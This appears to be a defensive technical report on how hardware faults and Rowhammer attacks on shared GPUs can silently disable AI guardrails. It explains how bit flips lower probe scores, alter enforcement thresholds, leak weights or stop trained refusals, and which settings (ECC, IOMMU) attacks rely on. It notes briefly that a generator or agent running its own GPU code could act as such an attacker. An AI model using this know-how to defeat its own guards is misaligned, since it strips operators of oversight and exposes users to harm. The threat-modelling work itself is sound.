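# Protecting AI guardrails from hardware faults on shared accelerators

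## Guards, accelerators and hardware faults

An AI guardrail inspects the inputs or outputs of an AI model and decides whether they may pass. Companies place guardrails around chatbots and agents so that, for example, a request for help with a chemical weapon goes unanswered even if the model would have answered it. A guardrail is itself a computation, often a separate neural network, and it runs on hardware that occasionally makes arithmetic errors. Frequently, the same hardware also runs the model it checks. In this report, the *guard* is the component that decides, the *generator* is the model whose inputs and outputs the guard checks, and the *enforcement point* is the code or circuit that releases or withholds the output according to the guard's decision.

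When a user sends a question to a chatbot, the text arrives at a server. The server's ordinary processor, the host CPU, holds the text in main memory and splits it into tokens, the word fragments that language models operate on. The host then copies the tokens into the memory of an accelerator, which has done no work until this point. An accelerator is a chip built for the large matrix multiplications that make up a neural network, and is usually a graphics processor (GPU).

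The input guard runs first. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are already in the accelerator's external memory. The chip fetches them block by block into small, fast on-chip memories, multiplies them by the numbers that represent the prompt, and produces a score or a short label such as "unsafe". The host copies that result back to main memory. If the guard permits the prompt, the generator runs next, either on the same accelerator or, when the operator has split a large model, across a group of others. For every token of the reply, the chips read the generator's weights again, or in some designs only part of them. They keep intermediate results for earlier tokens in external memory to avoid recomputing them.

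An output guard then checks the reply, using its own weights stored in an accelerator's external memory. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes newer Anthropic guards that evaluate tokens in batches as the generator produces them. Finally, the enforcement point, typically a few lines of code on the host CPU, compares the score with a threshold held in main memory and either sends the text on or holds it back.

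*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, describes products that screen only the input or only the output, and guards that score the prompt and reply in a single call. Checking the output may also delay the reply, because the operator has to buffer text before the user sees it. To keep latency low, OpenAI sometimes asynchronously runs its Safety Reasoner, a guard that reasons at length about what it reads, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a single-chip processor for language models. The reply can then reach the user before the verdict arrives, and the enforcement point can no longer withhold it even if the verdict is correct.

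### Kinds of guard

A guard can be a separate model, a classifier that reads a piece of content and decides whether it is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. Anthropic built one generation of its guards by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 3.5, a small language model, to check inputs, and paired it with an even smaller model to check outputs. Attackers got past the output model by having the generator disguise its replies, for instance by calling chemical reagents food flavourings, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. A separate classifier has its own weights and makes its own pass through the text, so an operator can put it on a different chip from the generator but does not have to. Such classifiers also tend to run on the same kind of chip as the generator. Artificial Analysis, for example, ran all but one of the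 guards it compared on B200-class GPUs, which are data-centre accelerators.

A probe is much smaller. As the generator processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text at that stage. The probe computes a score from them. In its simplest, linear form the score is

p = σ(wᵀψ + b),

where ψ is the list of activations, w and b are numbers fixed by training, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When p exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or passes it to a stronger guard. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain the attraction: the generator has already produced the activations, so the only extra cost is the probe. Their best probes, some of them more elaborate than the linear one, came close to the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash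 model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The work fed into probes that Google now runs on live Gemini traffic.

Probes also save memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared probes attached to a serving model with the common pattern of running a separate guard first. Peak GPU memory was 6.5 to 7.0 GB with the probes and 8.0 to 22.8 GB with the separate guards. A probe adds little overhead because it reuses the generator's forward pass on the generator's chip, but this also means that an error in the early layers reaches the probe as well as the reply. Kramár and colleagues read activations from a middle layer, and a probe placed there gives the same score regardless of any errors in later layers during that pass.

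Production systems often chain a probe with a stronger guard. Anthropic's current design runs a linear probe on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a combination of probe and separate classifier. It flags 0.05% of production traffic and needs less than a fortieth of the computation of the single large classifier. Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. A very low or very high score is final, and a language model classifies the cases in between, which can be fewer than one in ten. Both designs are sensible ways to save computation, but the stronger guard never checks an exchange that the probe has passed as harmless. A hardware error that lowers the probe's scores therefore disables both guards, even if the stronger one runs on a chip that has no fault.

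Rule and proof checkers are ordinary programs. A rule checker might compare an agent's command with a list of forbidden ones, or stop any payment above a set amount. A proof checker requires the output to come with a formal proof of some property, such as that a piece of code never writes outside its own memory, and verifies each step. These programs are usually small and run on the host CPU. Each input has one exact correct result, so two copies on different machines must agree to the last bit. Their coverage is limited because nobody has written a rule that captures "gives real help with a weapon", which is why operators use learned guards.

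All of these differ from a refusal trained into the generator. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and the generator computes those refusals from the same weights as its other replies. This leaves no separate verdict for an enforcement point to act on, and no separate check that the operator could move to another chip or run twice. Kramár and colleagues add guards because current training does not make refusals robust enough against attackers. Hardware faults are another reason to add them, because an error that changes what the generator computes may also change whether it refuses, and without a guard no other component could stop the result.

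### Inside the accelerator

Accelerators include GPUs, Google's tensor processing units, reprogrammable chips and a growing number of special-purpose chips, according to *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues. These designs have much in common when tracing a fault.

*ML Accelerator Reliability*, a presentation from MIT and the chip maker AMD (Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2025), describes the accelerator as an array of processing elements. Each element has a little storage and the logic to multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. A guard with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion such steps for every token it reads. The chip spreads these steps over the whole array, so one faulty element contributes to many results. The same element may run calculations for the guard at one moment and for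 the generator the next.

On-chip memory consists of registers, caches and scratch space close to the arithmetic units, and it holds values only while the chip needs them. A weight can be correct in external memory but wrong in the on-chip copy, and checking only external memory will not detect that error.

External memory holds what does not fit on the chip, including the weights of both guard and generator when they share an accelerator. It is DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh it many times a second. Three types are common. GDDR, used on graphics and workstation cards, consists of separate chips on the circuit board around the processor. HBM, used in most large data-centre accelerators, is a stack of memory dies beside the processor in the same package. LPDDR is low-power memory used in phones, laptops, embedded AI modules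 and some server parts.

The power supply and clock signal are less visible but reach the whole accelerator. At each clock tick, a circuit stores the result of one step and begins the next, so the result must arrive before the tick. When the supply voltage drops, transistors switch more slowly, and if a result arrives late, the circuit stores an old or incomplete value. Since many arithmetic units share one supply and one clock, a single disturbance can affect computations for both the guard and the generator at the same time.

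The driver is software on the host through which every program reaches the accelerator. It allocates memory, loads programs, and sets limits on power and clock speed. It also passes on the hardware's error reports, which is mostly how operators learn whether a chip has been correcting memory errors. A *shared accelerator* runs a guard and a generator, or several customers' programs, at once or in turn. The driver helps keep these programs apart.

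### From fault to wrong verdict

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines the terms engineers use here. A failure occurs when a system delivers something other than correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. This definition of "fault" includes software bugs and operators' mistakes, but a narrower one is enough for hardware, where a *fault* is a physical defect or disturbance and an *error* is the wrong value it produces.

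The probe illustrates how faults, errors and failures are connected. If wᵀψ + b is 3 for a harmful prompt, the score is about 0.95, and with a threshold of 0.5 the system blocks. Suppose a memory cell then loses its charge, which changes one of the weights in w. If the sum drops to 2.6, the score is 0.93 and the system still blocks, so the fault has caused an error but no failure. If the sum drops to −1, the score is 0.27 and the guard permits, which is a failure. Avižienis and colleagues note that one component's failure acts as an external fault on the next component. Here the enforcement point works correctly, but it releases the text because it receives "permit" from the guard.

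A guard can fail by permitting what it should have blocked (a *missed block*) or by blocking what it should have permitted (a *false block*). Users complain about false blocks, but a user who gets something the guard should have blocked has little reason to report it. An operator who relies on complaints will therefore hear mainly about false blocks.

A fault can also crash the program or produce a value that is not a number, and either is fairly easy to spot. *Silent data corruption*, by contrast, is a wrong result that causes no crash and raises no alarm. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate it with a chip that adds 1 and 1, returns 3 and keeps running. Such an error is hard to detect in a classifier's output, which is only one score or one word, because a wrong "safe" looks exactly like a right one.

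How long a fault lasts determines which remedies work. A *transient fault* disturbs one operation or stored value and then disappears; the usual example is a particle striking the chip. An *intermittent fault* comes and goes at the same spot, for instance where a connection has developed too much resistance and fails only under some conditions. A *stuck-at fault* is permanent and holds a signal or bit at 0 or 1 regardless of the value it should have. Deutsch and colleagues name electromigration, the slow displacement of metal by the current in a wire, as a cause of permanent faults. Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, to include transient hardware faults and software bugs that are hard to reproduce.

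| Fault | Same input again, same chip | After reloading the weights to the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Transient, in an arithmetic unit | Right result | Right result |
| Transient, in a stored weight | Same wrong weight, possibly the same wrong verdict | Right result |
| Intermittent | Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | No lasting cure |
| Stuck-at | Wrong whenever the work uses the damaged part and needs the other bit value | No cure |

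The second row is easy to misread. The disturbance lasts only an instant, but the wrong weight stays in memory and the guard uses it for every verdict until something overwrites it. Stuck-at faults can cause damage in a fixed pattern. Deutsch and colleagues traced a stuck bit in the weight logic of one processing element in NVDLA, an NVIDIA accelerator design, and found that it corrupts every calculation for a particular pairing of input and output channels. Running the guard twice on the same element can therefore give the same wrong answer both times, so agreement between the runs doesn't show that the answer is correct.

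### Natural and deliberate faults

Natural faults come from ageing, production defects, radiation and disturbances on the power line. People can also cause faults on purpose. Islam and colleagues list manipulation of voltage and clock, electromagnetic interference and lasers, most of which require access to the machine or its controls. With Rowhammer, a program can flip bits in memory by repeatedly accessing physically neighbouring rows, without anyone touching the hardware. On a shared accelerator, that program might belong to a *co-tenant*, another customer on the same chip or host. Islam and colleagues' group has studied Rowhammer and other fault attacks on models that share an accelerator, though they call the work preliminary and say it focuses more on the models than on any particular chip.

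A flipped bit has the same effect whether a cosmic particle or an attacker caused it. Natural faults occur at random, and most don't affect a guard's verdict, but an attacker can target the bits that do and try again after a failure. A protection that works well enough against random faults may therefore be inadequate against deliberate ones.

Both attackers and testers inject faults, so the term "fault injection" does not by itself imply an attack. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 160 papers and code repositories, treats fault injection mainly as a way to test whether a system tolerates faults before real ones occur.

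"Differential fault injection", a phrase used in discussions of AI hardware, loosely refers to causing faults deliberately for *differential fault analysis*. This cryptographic method compares correct and deliberately faulted outputs for the same input to learn something secret from the difference. It dates from 1997, when *Differential Fault Analysis of Secret Key Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1997) applied it to ciphers in which both parties hold the same key, and *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 1997) showed what faults do to other cryptographic schemes. The expanded version of the second paper, *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001), describes a hypothetical sealed box that holds a key and occasionally outputs a wrong value. With one common way of computing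 RSA digital signatures, a correct and a faulty signature of the same message are enough to expose the key. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton called their attacks theoretical at the time. Their simplest remedy was for the box to verify each value before outputting it.

An attacker who only wants a guard to let a harmful reply through needs one wrong verdict and doesn't have to compare it with a correct one. The differential method is relevant when an attacker compares right and wrong verdicts on the same input to infer what the operator keeps secret, such as the guard's weights or threshold.

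### A checker on the hardware it shares

The usual protection against unreliable parts is to use more than one of each. Avižienis and colleagues point out that this works against physical faults, even with identical copies, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. A guard and a generator on one accelerator share memory, arithmetic units and a power supply, so one cause can make both go wrong together, which is called a *common-cause failure*. The main concern is a failure in which the generator produces something it would normally refuse and the guard lets it pass.

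Deutsch and colleagues simulated the training of AlexNet, an older image classifier, on an accelerator with one bit stuck at 0. Accuracy on the training images, computed with the fault present, showed no obvious change. Accuracy on the validation images, computed without the fault, was severely degraded compared with about 79% for a healthy run. They think the model had adapted to the fault. A guard in service does not learn from its errors in that way, so the result does not carry over directly. But it does show that a measurement taken with a fault present can miss the damage, which raises doubt about whether a checker can be relied on when it runs on the hardware that may fail.

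## Deciding which faults to protect against

How far an operator can rely on a guard depends on which faults are likely to occur in its hardware. Security engineers work this out in a threat model, which lists what could go wrong, what it would take to cause each event, and which events the design has to withstand. Without one, an operator can easily spend money on the wrong protection, for instance by moving the guard to its own accelerator to isolate it from other tenants when there are none, while leaving the memory's error correction switched off.

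The table lists five sources of faults that can affect a guard on an accelerator. Evidence is "strong" if people have counted or demonstrated such faults on hardware in ordinary use. An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits that let hardware correct or detect flipped bits.

| Source | Access needed | Hardware affected | How long the fault lasts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural defects and radiation | None | Any part: arithmetic units, on-chip and external memory, links between chips | From a single operation to the life of the chip | Strong. Operators have counted events in large training clusters, though only those they noticed |
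| Co-tenant running ordinary code | Permission to run programs on the same accelerator | External memory and, through it, possibly the host | A flipped bit stays until something overwrites it | Strong for some cards with GDDR6 memory and ECC off, weak for data-centre cards with HBM |
| Operator of the host | Administrator rights on the server | Power and clock limits, memory settings, driver, main memory | As long as the setting stays in place | The ability comes with the job. Operators have little reason to use faults, because they have easier means |
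| Person with physical access | Time alone with the device | Power supply, clock, the chips themselves | Often one operation, but the person can repeat it | Good for small devices in the laboratory, thinner for large accelerators |
| Supply chain | A part in designing, making, shipping or repairing the hardware | Any part, including built-in software | Usually permanent, possibly dormant at first | Weakest for deliberate tampering, which rests on argument more than on counts |

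One source of faults can become another. A co-tenant who takes over the host gains all of its operator's powers, and a faulty part that factory testing missed shows up later as a natural defect.

### Natural faults in large fleets

The best figures on hardware faults come from training large language models. A training run uses thousands of accelerators for one job, so a single bad chip can stop or spoil the whole run, and engineers look for the cause. They don't have the same reason to investigate a guardrail that occasionally returns a wrong "safe".

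Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that failures of the GPUs and the links between them caused 30% of the stops, and failures of the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (HBM) another 17%. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) puts the share of silent data corruption at 1.4%. If that is a share of all 419 stops, it comes to about six events, one every nine days. The same paper cites a rate of one every week or two for the training of Google's Gemini models.

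Six events on that many GPUs in 54 days is roughly one every 400 years for a single GPU. At that rate, an operator whose guard runs on eight GPUs would see one about every fifty years. This estimate doesn't justify ignoring the problem, partly because the count includes only errors that somebody discovered. It leaves out silent errors that never stopped the job or disturbed the training curve, so the true rate is higher by an unknown amount.

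Errors are also concentrated on a few machines, which the average doesn't show. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* reports that Meta found silent data corruption on about one machine in 1,000 in its fleet, but doesn't give the fleet's size. A machine with a defective chip may produce errors every day, whenever its work uses the damaged part, while the other 999 run for years without trouble. The operator therefore needs to know the chance that at least one of the guard's machines is defective. That chance is 0.1% for a guard on one machine and about 39% for a guard on 500, assuming that Meta's figure applies to those machines and that defects occur independently.

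Google, Meta and Alibaba published the earlier observations that made engineers take silent data corruption seriously. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* classes these as studies of CPU clusters, so they are only background for accelerators. They still matter for rule checkers and the enforcement point, because a CPU that compares a score with the threshold incorrectly can release a reply that should have been blocked based on the guard's score.

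The Llama 3 figures are a few years old, since the model came out in 2024, although papers from 2026 still quote them. More recent evidence indicates that the problem persists but doesn't give a new rate. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta describes adding AMD's MI350X accelerators to a fleet that had been all NVIDIA. Its engineers met three new kinds of failure at scale: silent data corruption, problems in the HBM's reliability features, and faults in memory access between the accelerator's dies. As they resolved these problems, the rate of failed training runs fell to less than half its peak. An operator who moves a guard to a new type of accelerator should allow for a similar period of early trouble.

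Meta also reports that models trained on the two makes of hardware have training losses within 0.3% of each other. This is reassuring for training, where a single wrong product among trillions usually has little effect, but less so for a guard, because a handful of wrong verdicts would not change an average like that.

A threat model should allow for natural faults that do more than flip one bit in one weight. Many studies of how models respond to errors have used error patterns made up in software. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* instead simulated faults in individual logic gates of a production-class data-centre GPU, using three million simulator-hours in total, and recorded the resulting errors. The paper describes errors that change several bits of a number together and errors that line up across a warp, a group of threads that the GPU runs in step. One bad gate can therefore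 damage a whole block of a guard's intermediate results.

Silent errors are also a small minority of hardware failures. For each silent error in the Llama 3 training run, around thirty failures of GPUs, links or memory stopped the job. A guard on similar hardware will probably crash or stop answering far more often than it will silently return a wrong verdict, so the threat model needs to cover guard outages as well as wrong verdicts.

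### Co-tenants and GPU memory

For about a decade, Rowhammer was mostly a problem for memory attached to CPUs. Then *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated bit flips in the memory of a discrete GPU, one that sits on its own card. The card was an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation model that cloud companies also rent out. The paper reports eight flips across the four memory banks tested. A bank is one of the many separately addressed blocks of a memory chip.

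A single bit flip can ruin a neural network, though some flips do almost no harm. Four of the eight flips were tried on five image classifiers. Two barely changed the accuracy, but either of the other two was enough to ruin all five classifiers, and the accuracy of one fell from 80% to about 0.1%. A guard that is a neural network keeps its weights in the same kind of memory, and nothing in this result suggests that it would be more resistant. It is less clear how such a guard would fail, because one with only two possible answers might block everything or permit everything.

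Three more studies appeared in April 2026. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) tested 25 cards and averaged about 1,000 flips per gigabyte tested on the vulnerable ones, compared with 44 for the 2025 method on the same cards. The vulnerable cards were all the same model, but their individual averages ranged from 233 to 4,051, so a clean test of one card is weak evidence that another is safe. *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) found more than 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues) tested the RTX A6000 again.

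All three groups went well beyond damaging weights. Starting from a program with ordinary user rights, they gained read and write access to all of the GPU's memory, and then to the host's memory. The second step depends partly on the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can access. Wan and colleagues reached the host only with the IOMMU off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) gives the same condition for *GDDRHammer* and adds that a server's firmware settings leave the IOMMU off by default. The *GPUBreach* attack took control of the host with the IOMMU on.

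| Study | Cards with flips | Cards without flips | Settings the result depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | RTX A6000 (GDDR6) | RTX 3080 (GDDR6), A100 (HBM2e) | ECC off |
| *GDDRHammer* | 16 of 17 RTX A6000 (GDDR6) | All 8 RTX 6000 Ada (GDDR6X, according to the paper) | ECC off, and IOMMU off to reach the host |
| *GeForge* | RTX 3060 | None listed | IOMMU off to reach the host |
| *GPUBreach* | RTX A6000 (GDDR6) | None listed | ECC off, but the attack reached the host with the IOMMU on |

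Press accounts sometimes report these results imprecisely. Tom's Hardware, for example, wrote that *GDDRHammer* tested 25 cards with GDDR6 memory, but the paper describes eight of the 25 as having GDDR6X. Those eight also belong to a newer generation of GPU, so it is hard to tell whether the memory or something else about the newer cards prevented the flips. Hu and colleagues leave that question to future work.

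Companies tend to run their largest models on data-centre accelerators with HBM, and none of the four studies flipped a bit on these. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar say on their project page that they think the H100, which has HBM3, and the RTX 5090, which has GDDR7, are currently unaffected, because ECC inside the memory chips probably hides single flips. They infer this from the design and could be wrong. *GPUHammer* notes that other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips on dedicated test equipment, and Lin, Yan and colleagues cite an NVIDIA security notice which suggests that several generations of its GPUs may be affected, up to the recent Blackwell. A threat model can fairly record "no flips so far" for HBM accelerators, but it should date the entry.

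NVIDIA advised the researchers to turn ECC on. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar report that this slowed machine-learning programs on the RTX A6000 by 3 to 10% and took up about 6% of the memory, which they consider reasonable. ECC is off by default on these cards, and many users evidently leave it off. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers renting out the A6000 and the smaller A4000 with ECC off. But Hu and colleagues call ECC a stopgap, and *GPUThor* (2026) describes an attack on GPUs that have it switched on.

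The risk also depends on how customers share the card. The 2025 attack on another customer's data worked only if both customers had data in the same memory bank. Two NVIDIA features prevent this. Multi-Instance GPU divides the card's memory among customers along hardware boundaries, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode assigns whole GPUs to one protected virtual machine. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar say that either would have stopped their attack, though they did not explore new attacks designed for those settings. Ordinary time-sharing, in which customers take turns on the same card, does not provide this separation.

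For a guard, the most worrying part of the 2026 results is that an attack can move from the GPU to the host. An attacker who can write to main memory can change the enforcement point's threshold without having to fool the guard. Moving the guard to a second accelerator in the same server would not help against this. Lin, Yan and colleagues also altered a shared program library in GPU memory, and the accuracy of models that used it fell from as much as 80% to 0. A guard and a generator that call the same library would both go wrong, even if all their weights were still correct.

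They also mention earlier research in which Rowhammer on a GPU made a large language model stop refusing requests it had been trained to refuse. So protection has to cover both the trained refusal and the separate guard if untrusted programs can reach the memory that holds them.

A co-tenant is anyone or anything that can run its own programs on the accelerator. This includes a customer who rents time on the same card, an employee with an account on a shared workstation, and an AI agent that writes and runs its own code on the GPU. A person who only sends prompts to a chatbot does not run programs there and cannot carry out any of these attacks. Lin, Yan and colleagues stress that their attack works on a machine with a single customer, because it needs only one malicious program with access to the GPU. If an operator lets the generator run GPU code on the guard's card, the generator is therefore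 a co-tenant, even if no other customer uses the card.

### Host operators, physical access and the supply chain

The operator of the host can use the driver to lower the accelerator's voltage, raise its clock speed or disable its memory protection. A malicious operator would have little reason to do so, because the same administrator rights allow them to edit the threshold, replace the guard's weights or delete the call to the guard. Deliberate faults by the operator matter only when the design blocks those easier options, as confidential computing tries to do by protecting a customer's programs from the company that runs the server. A customer who relies on that protection should ask whether it also covers the power and clock settings.

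Careless operators are a more ordinary concern. The GDDR6 results depended on settings that are the default on many machines. Customers may be careless too. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar note that AWS and Google Cloud let a customer's virtual machine switch ECC off. Someone who wants a few per cent more speed can remove this protection without knowing that a guard depends on it, which is a good reason to treat these settings as part of the guard and check them.

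Attacks that require physical access, such as those using lasers or electromagnetic pulses, mostly disturb a computation for an instant and leave no trace in memory. However, someone who holds the device can keep trying until an attempt succeeds, and can buy a second device to practise on. Few people have that kind of access in a locked data centre, and those who do could achieve more with simpler sabotage, such as unplugging a cable. The risk is greater for phones, vehicles, cameras and robots, because their owners have as much time as they want and sometimes have a motive.

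Although discussions of the supply chain usually focus on hidden circuits added on purpose, which buyers should take seriously for military or similar uses, a batch of parts with a shared weakness is a more likely problem. All 25 cards that Hu and colleagues tested had Samsung memory, and 16 of the 17 older ones could be made to flip bits. An operator who buys two identical cards, one for the guard and one for the generator, may well get the same maker's memory, and therefore the same weakness, in both. Buyers also cannot easily sort good memory from bad. GPU memory is soldered to the card, which makes large-scale testing expensive, according to Lin, Qu and Saileshwar.

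### How much the threat matters

There is a good case for spending little of a guard team's time on deliberate faults, because prompt attacks are much easier. An attacker with an account and some patience can disguise a reply to get it past the guard, as attackers did with Anthropic's earlier output model. A Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the guard's own card, the card's memory has to be susceptible, and ECC has to be off unless the attacker can defeat it. The researchers who developed these attacks also spent much of their effort on undocumented details of one company's cards, as would anyone starting from nothing. However, *GPUHammer*, *GDDRHammer* and *GPUBreach* have all released code, which reduces that last obstacle.

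Such an attack looks even more roundabout given that anyone can download an open-weight model, retrain it to answer without refusals, and run it with no guard. This produces much the same text without disturbing the memory of someone else's server. Even Google, which has something to lose, does not seem to have been alarmed. It paid the *GPUBreach* researchers a bounty of $600, although the sum may reflect the rules of its bounty programme as much as its opinion of the danger.

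This argument is convincing when the attacker wants some text and can get an equivalent elsewhere. It fails when a company ships a proprietary model inside a phone, a car or a sealed server and encrypts the weights so that only that device can use them. The owner has the hardware but can't make an altered copy of the model. If the model also resists malicious prompts well, a fault is one of the few remaining ways to change what it does. Faults can even break the restriction to one device. Lin, Yan and colleagues used faults to read a language model's weights out of GPU memory, and a thief who has the weights can run an altered copy.

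The comparison also fails for models that control machinery. An altered copy of a forklift's controller running on a laptop can't move the forklift. An attacker who wants the forklift to do something dangerous has to defeat the guard on that forklift, and may not be able to do that with prompts if the controller receives its commands from a closed warehouse system. A false block can also do as much damage here as a missed block. For example, a guard that wrongly stops a vehicle from moving while it is on a level crossing can leave it in the path of a train.

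A hardware fault can also affect more people than a prompt attack. A successful prompt attack normally gets one person one reply, while a changed weight in a shared guard affects every customer's exchanges until the operator reloads the guard, and it leaves no suspicious prompt in the logs. A fault is more useful to someone who wants to sabotage a service, perhaps by making it refuse harmless requests, than to someone who wants harmful instructions.

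Natural faults happen however expensive an attack would be, because they don't need an attacker. They affect both proprietary and open models, in both HBM and GDDR6 memory, even in buildings that no attacker can enter. Their rarity is a fair argument against protecting a guardrail that runs on a few machines, but the argument weakens as the number of machines grows.

A team protecting a hosted chatbot should give prompt attacks much higher priority than deliberate hardware faults. Turning on ECC and the IOMMU and keeping strangers' programs off the guard's accelerators are still worth doing, because they take little effort and remove most of what the published attacks relied on. Every threat model should include natural faults, and the threat model for any device that leaves the operator's possession should also include physical attacks.

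### Two worked examples

Suppose a company runs a chatbot in its own data centre, on 250 servers with eight HBM accelerators each. The guard and generator share the accelerators, ECC is on, and no outside customers use the machines. At the Llama 3 rate, 2,000 accelerators would produce a noticed silent error about every ten weeks. If the guard does 5% of the computing, such an error would affect it roughly once every four years, and many of those errors would leave its verdict unchanged.

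Those numbers look reassuring, but they describe only scattered errors. If one machine in 1,000 is defective, there is also about a 22% chance that at least one of the 250 servers has a lasting defect. Every verdict from that server would be suspect until somebody found the defect.

| Source | Protect against it? | Working assumption for the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Natural defects and radiation | Yes, before anything else | A few noticed errors a year across the site, possibly most of them from one server, and many more crashes than silent errors |
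| Co-tenant | Only the company's own programs | No outsider runs code on the accelerators. Code that an agent writes and runs there counts as a co-tenant's |
| Operator of the host | Mistakes yes, malice no | Administrators could switch the guard off directly, so faults add nothing to their powers. They may forget to restore ECC or the IOMMU after a repair |
| Person with physical access | No | The site's locks and entry records deal with this, and an intruder could do simpler damage |
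| Supply chain | Shared weaknesses yes, hidden circuits no | Servers from one delivery may have the same defect, so two of them are not fully independent |

The company can justify leaving malicious administrators out of its threat model only because it employs the administrators. If it rented the servers, another firm would operate the host, and the company would have to decide how far to trust that firm and write the decision down.

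Now suppose a manufacturer sells 5,000 delivery robots that work on public pavements. Each has one embedded module whose processor and accelerator share LPDDR memory. The generator plans movements, a learned guard rejects dangerous plans, and a rule checker caps the speed. The manufacturer encrypts the weights and doesn't want the robots' owners to change them.

Almost every entry in the table changes. The owner controls the host but is not supposed to control the guard, so the operator becomes a possible attacker. The processor and accelerator also share LPDDR, so a program on either could disturb the memory of both. In earlier work that Hu and colleagues cite, researchers flipped bits in LPDDR3 memory from a phone's built-in graphics processor.

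| Source | Protect against it? | Working assumption for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Natural defects and radiation | Yes | About one noticed silent error a month across all 5,000 robots, if the Llama 3 rate applied and they ran day and night. Heat, vibration and worn batteries could make it worse |
| Co-tenant | Yes, if the robot accepts other companies' apps | Any app may try to disturb the shared memory. With only the manufacturer's signed software on board, this risk is small |
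| Operator of the host | Yes | The owner may want a faster or less cautious robot and can change any setting that the manufacturer has not locked |
| Person with physical access | Yes, a high priority | A thief or an owner can open the case, make as many attempts as they like, and practise on a second robot |
| Supply chain | Partly | Repair shops may fit replacement modules that the manufacturer never tested |

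The monthly figure is the least certain number in the table because it comes from H100 GPUs in cooled buildings. An embedded module in the rain could have fewer errors or many more. The manufacturer should replace the figure with its own count as soon as the robots report their errors.

It will also have to decide how much protection is enough. A skilled person with laboratory equipment and an opened robot can probably defeat that robot's guard eventually, and trying to rule this out could cost more than the robot sells for. A more practical aim is to limit the damage to one machine, for example by giving each robot its own encryption key, so that breaking into one doesn't unlock the other 4,999.

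## Listing what the guard and the generator share

In both worked examples, the guard and the generator run on the same hardware, but what they share can range from a power cable to a set of weights. The surest way to find the shared parts is to follow one request through the system and list everything it uses.

### Following one request

An operator can build the inventory in six steps:

1. Choose one request and one guard check. Many products run several checks in different places, and each check needs its own list.
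2. Follow the generator's work from the arrival of the text until the reply reaches the enforcement point. At each stage, note what does the computing, where the data is, which table the software uses to find it, and which program runs.
3. Follow the guard's work in the same way until its verdict reaches the enforcement point.
4. Go back to start-up. Note where both sets of weights and programs came from, and which software set up the accelerator.
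5. Add the parts that no trace of a request will show: the power supply, the clock and the cooling.
6. Mark every item that is on both lists, note who can change it, and note where the guard reads something that the generator computed. Name the physical part ("memory of GPU 3"), because two entries that both say "GPU memory" may or may not be the same thing.

The serving engine, the program that queues requests and runs them on the accelerator, adds several easily overlooked items to the list. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes how vLLM, a widely used engine, handles a request. A central scheduler first assigns blocks of accelerator memory to the request. These blocks hold the KV cache, the model's intermediate results ("keys" and "values") for earlier tokens. They can be anywhere in memory,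 so the engine keeps a block table of their locations, which the accelerator needs in every attention layer. When the request is finished, the blocks go back to a common pool.

A guard that runs in the same engine as the generator uses the same scheduler, table and pool. vLLM can reuse blocks for later requests that start with the same text, such as the operator's standing instructions, even after the blocks have returned to the pool. A wrong value in one of these blocks can affect many requests.

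The GPU has its own address tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical memory locations. Compiled code also belongs on the list, since two quite different models may call the same matrix multiplication routine and even use the same copy of it.

One way to find gaps is to check the list against the six layers that Yu and colleagues use to classify AI system failures: service, model, framework, toolkit, platform and infrastructure. If the list has entries only for the top and bottom layers, it is probably missing the software in between.

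### Five common arrangements

A probe on the generator's activations has only a short list of weights and a threshold of its own. Cunningham and colleagues also describe probes that combine activations from several layers. The operator should record the deepest layer that the probe reads, since everything up to that layer is shared. The stronger guard in Cunningham and colleagues' production system also uses the probe's score, so it depends partly on the generator's computation.

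A guard can also be an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes what an existing model does. Li and colleagues list safety checking among the jobs for which developers use adapters. With LoRA, the usual type, the adapted model multiplies by W + Δ instead of the base model's weight matrix W. Δ takes up little memory because it is the product of two thin matrices. One copy of the base model can then work as the generator without the adapter and as the guard with it, so a wrong value in W affects both roles.

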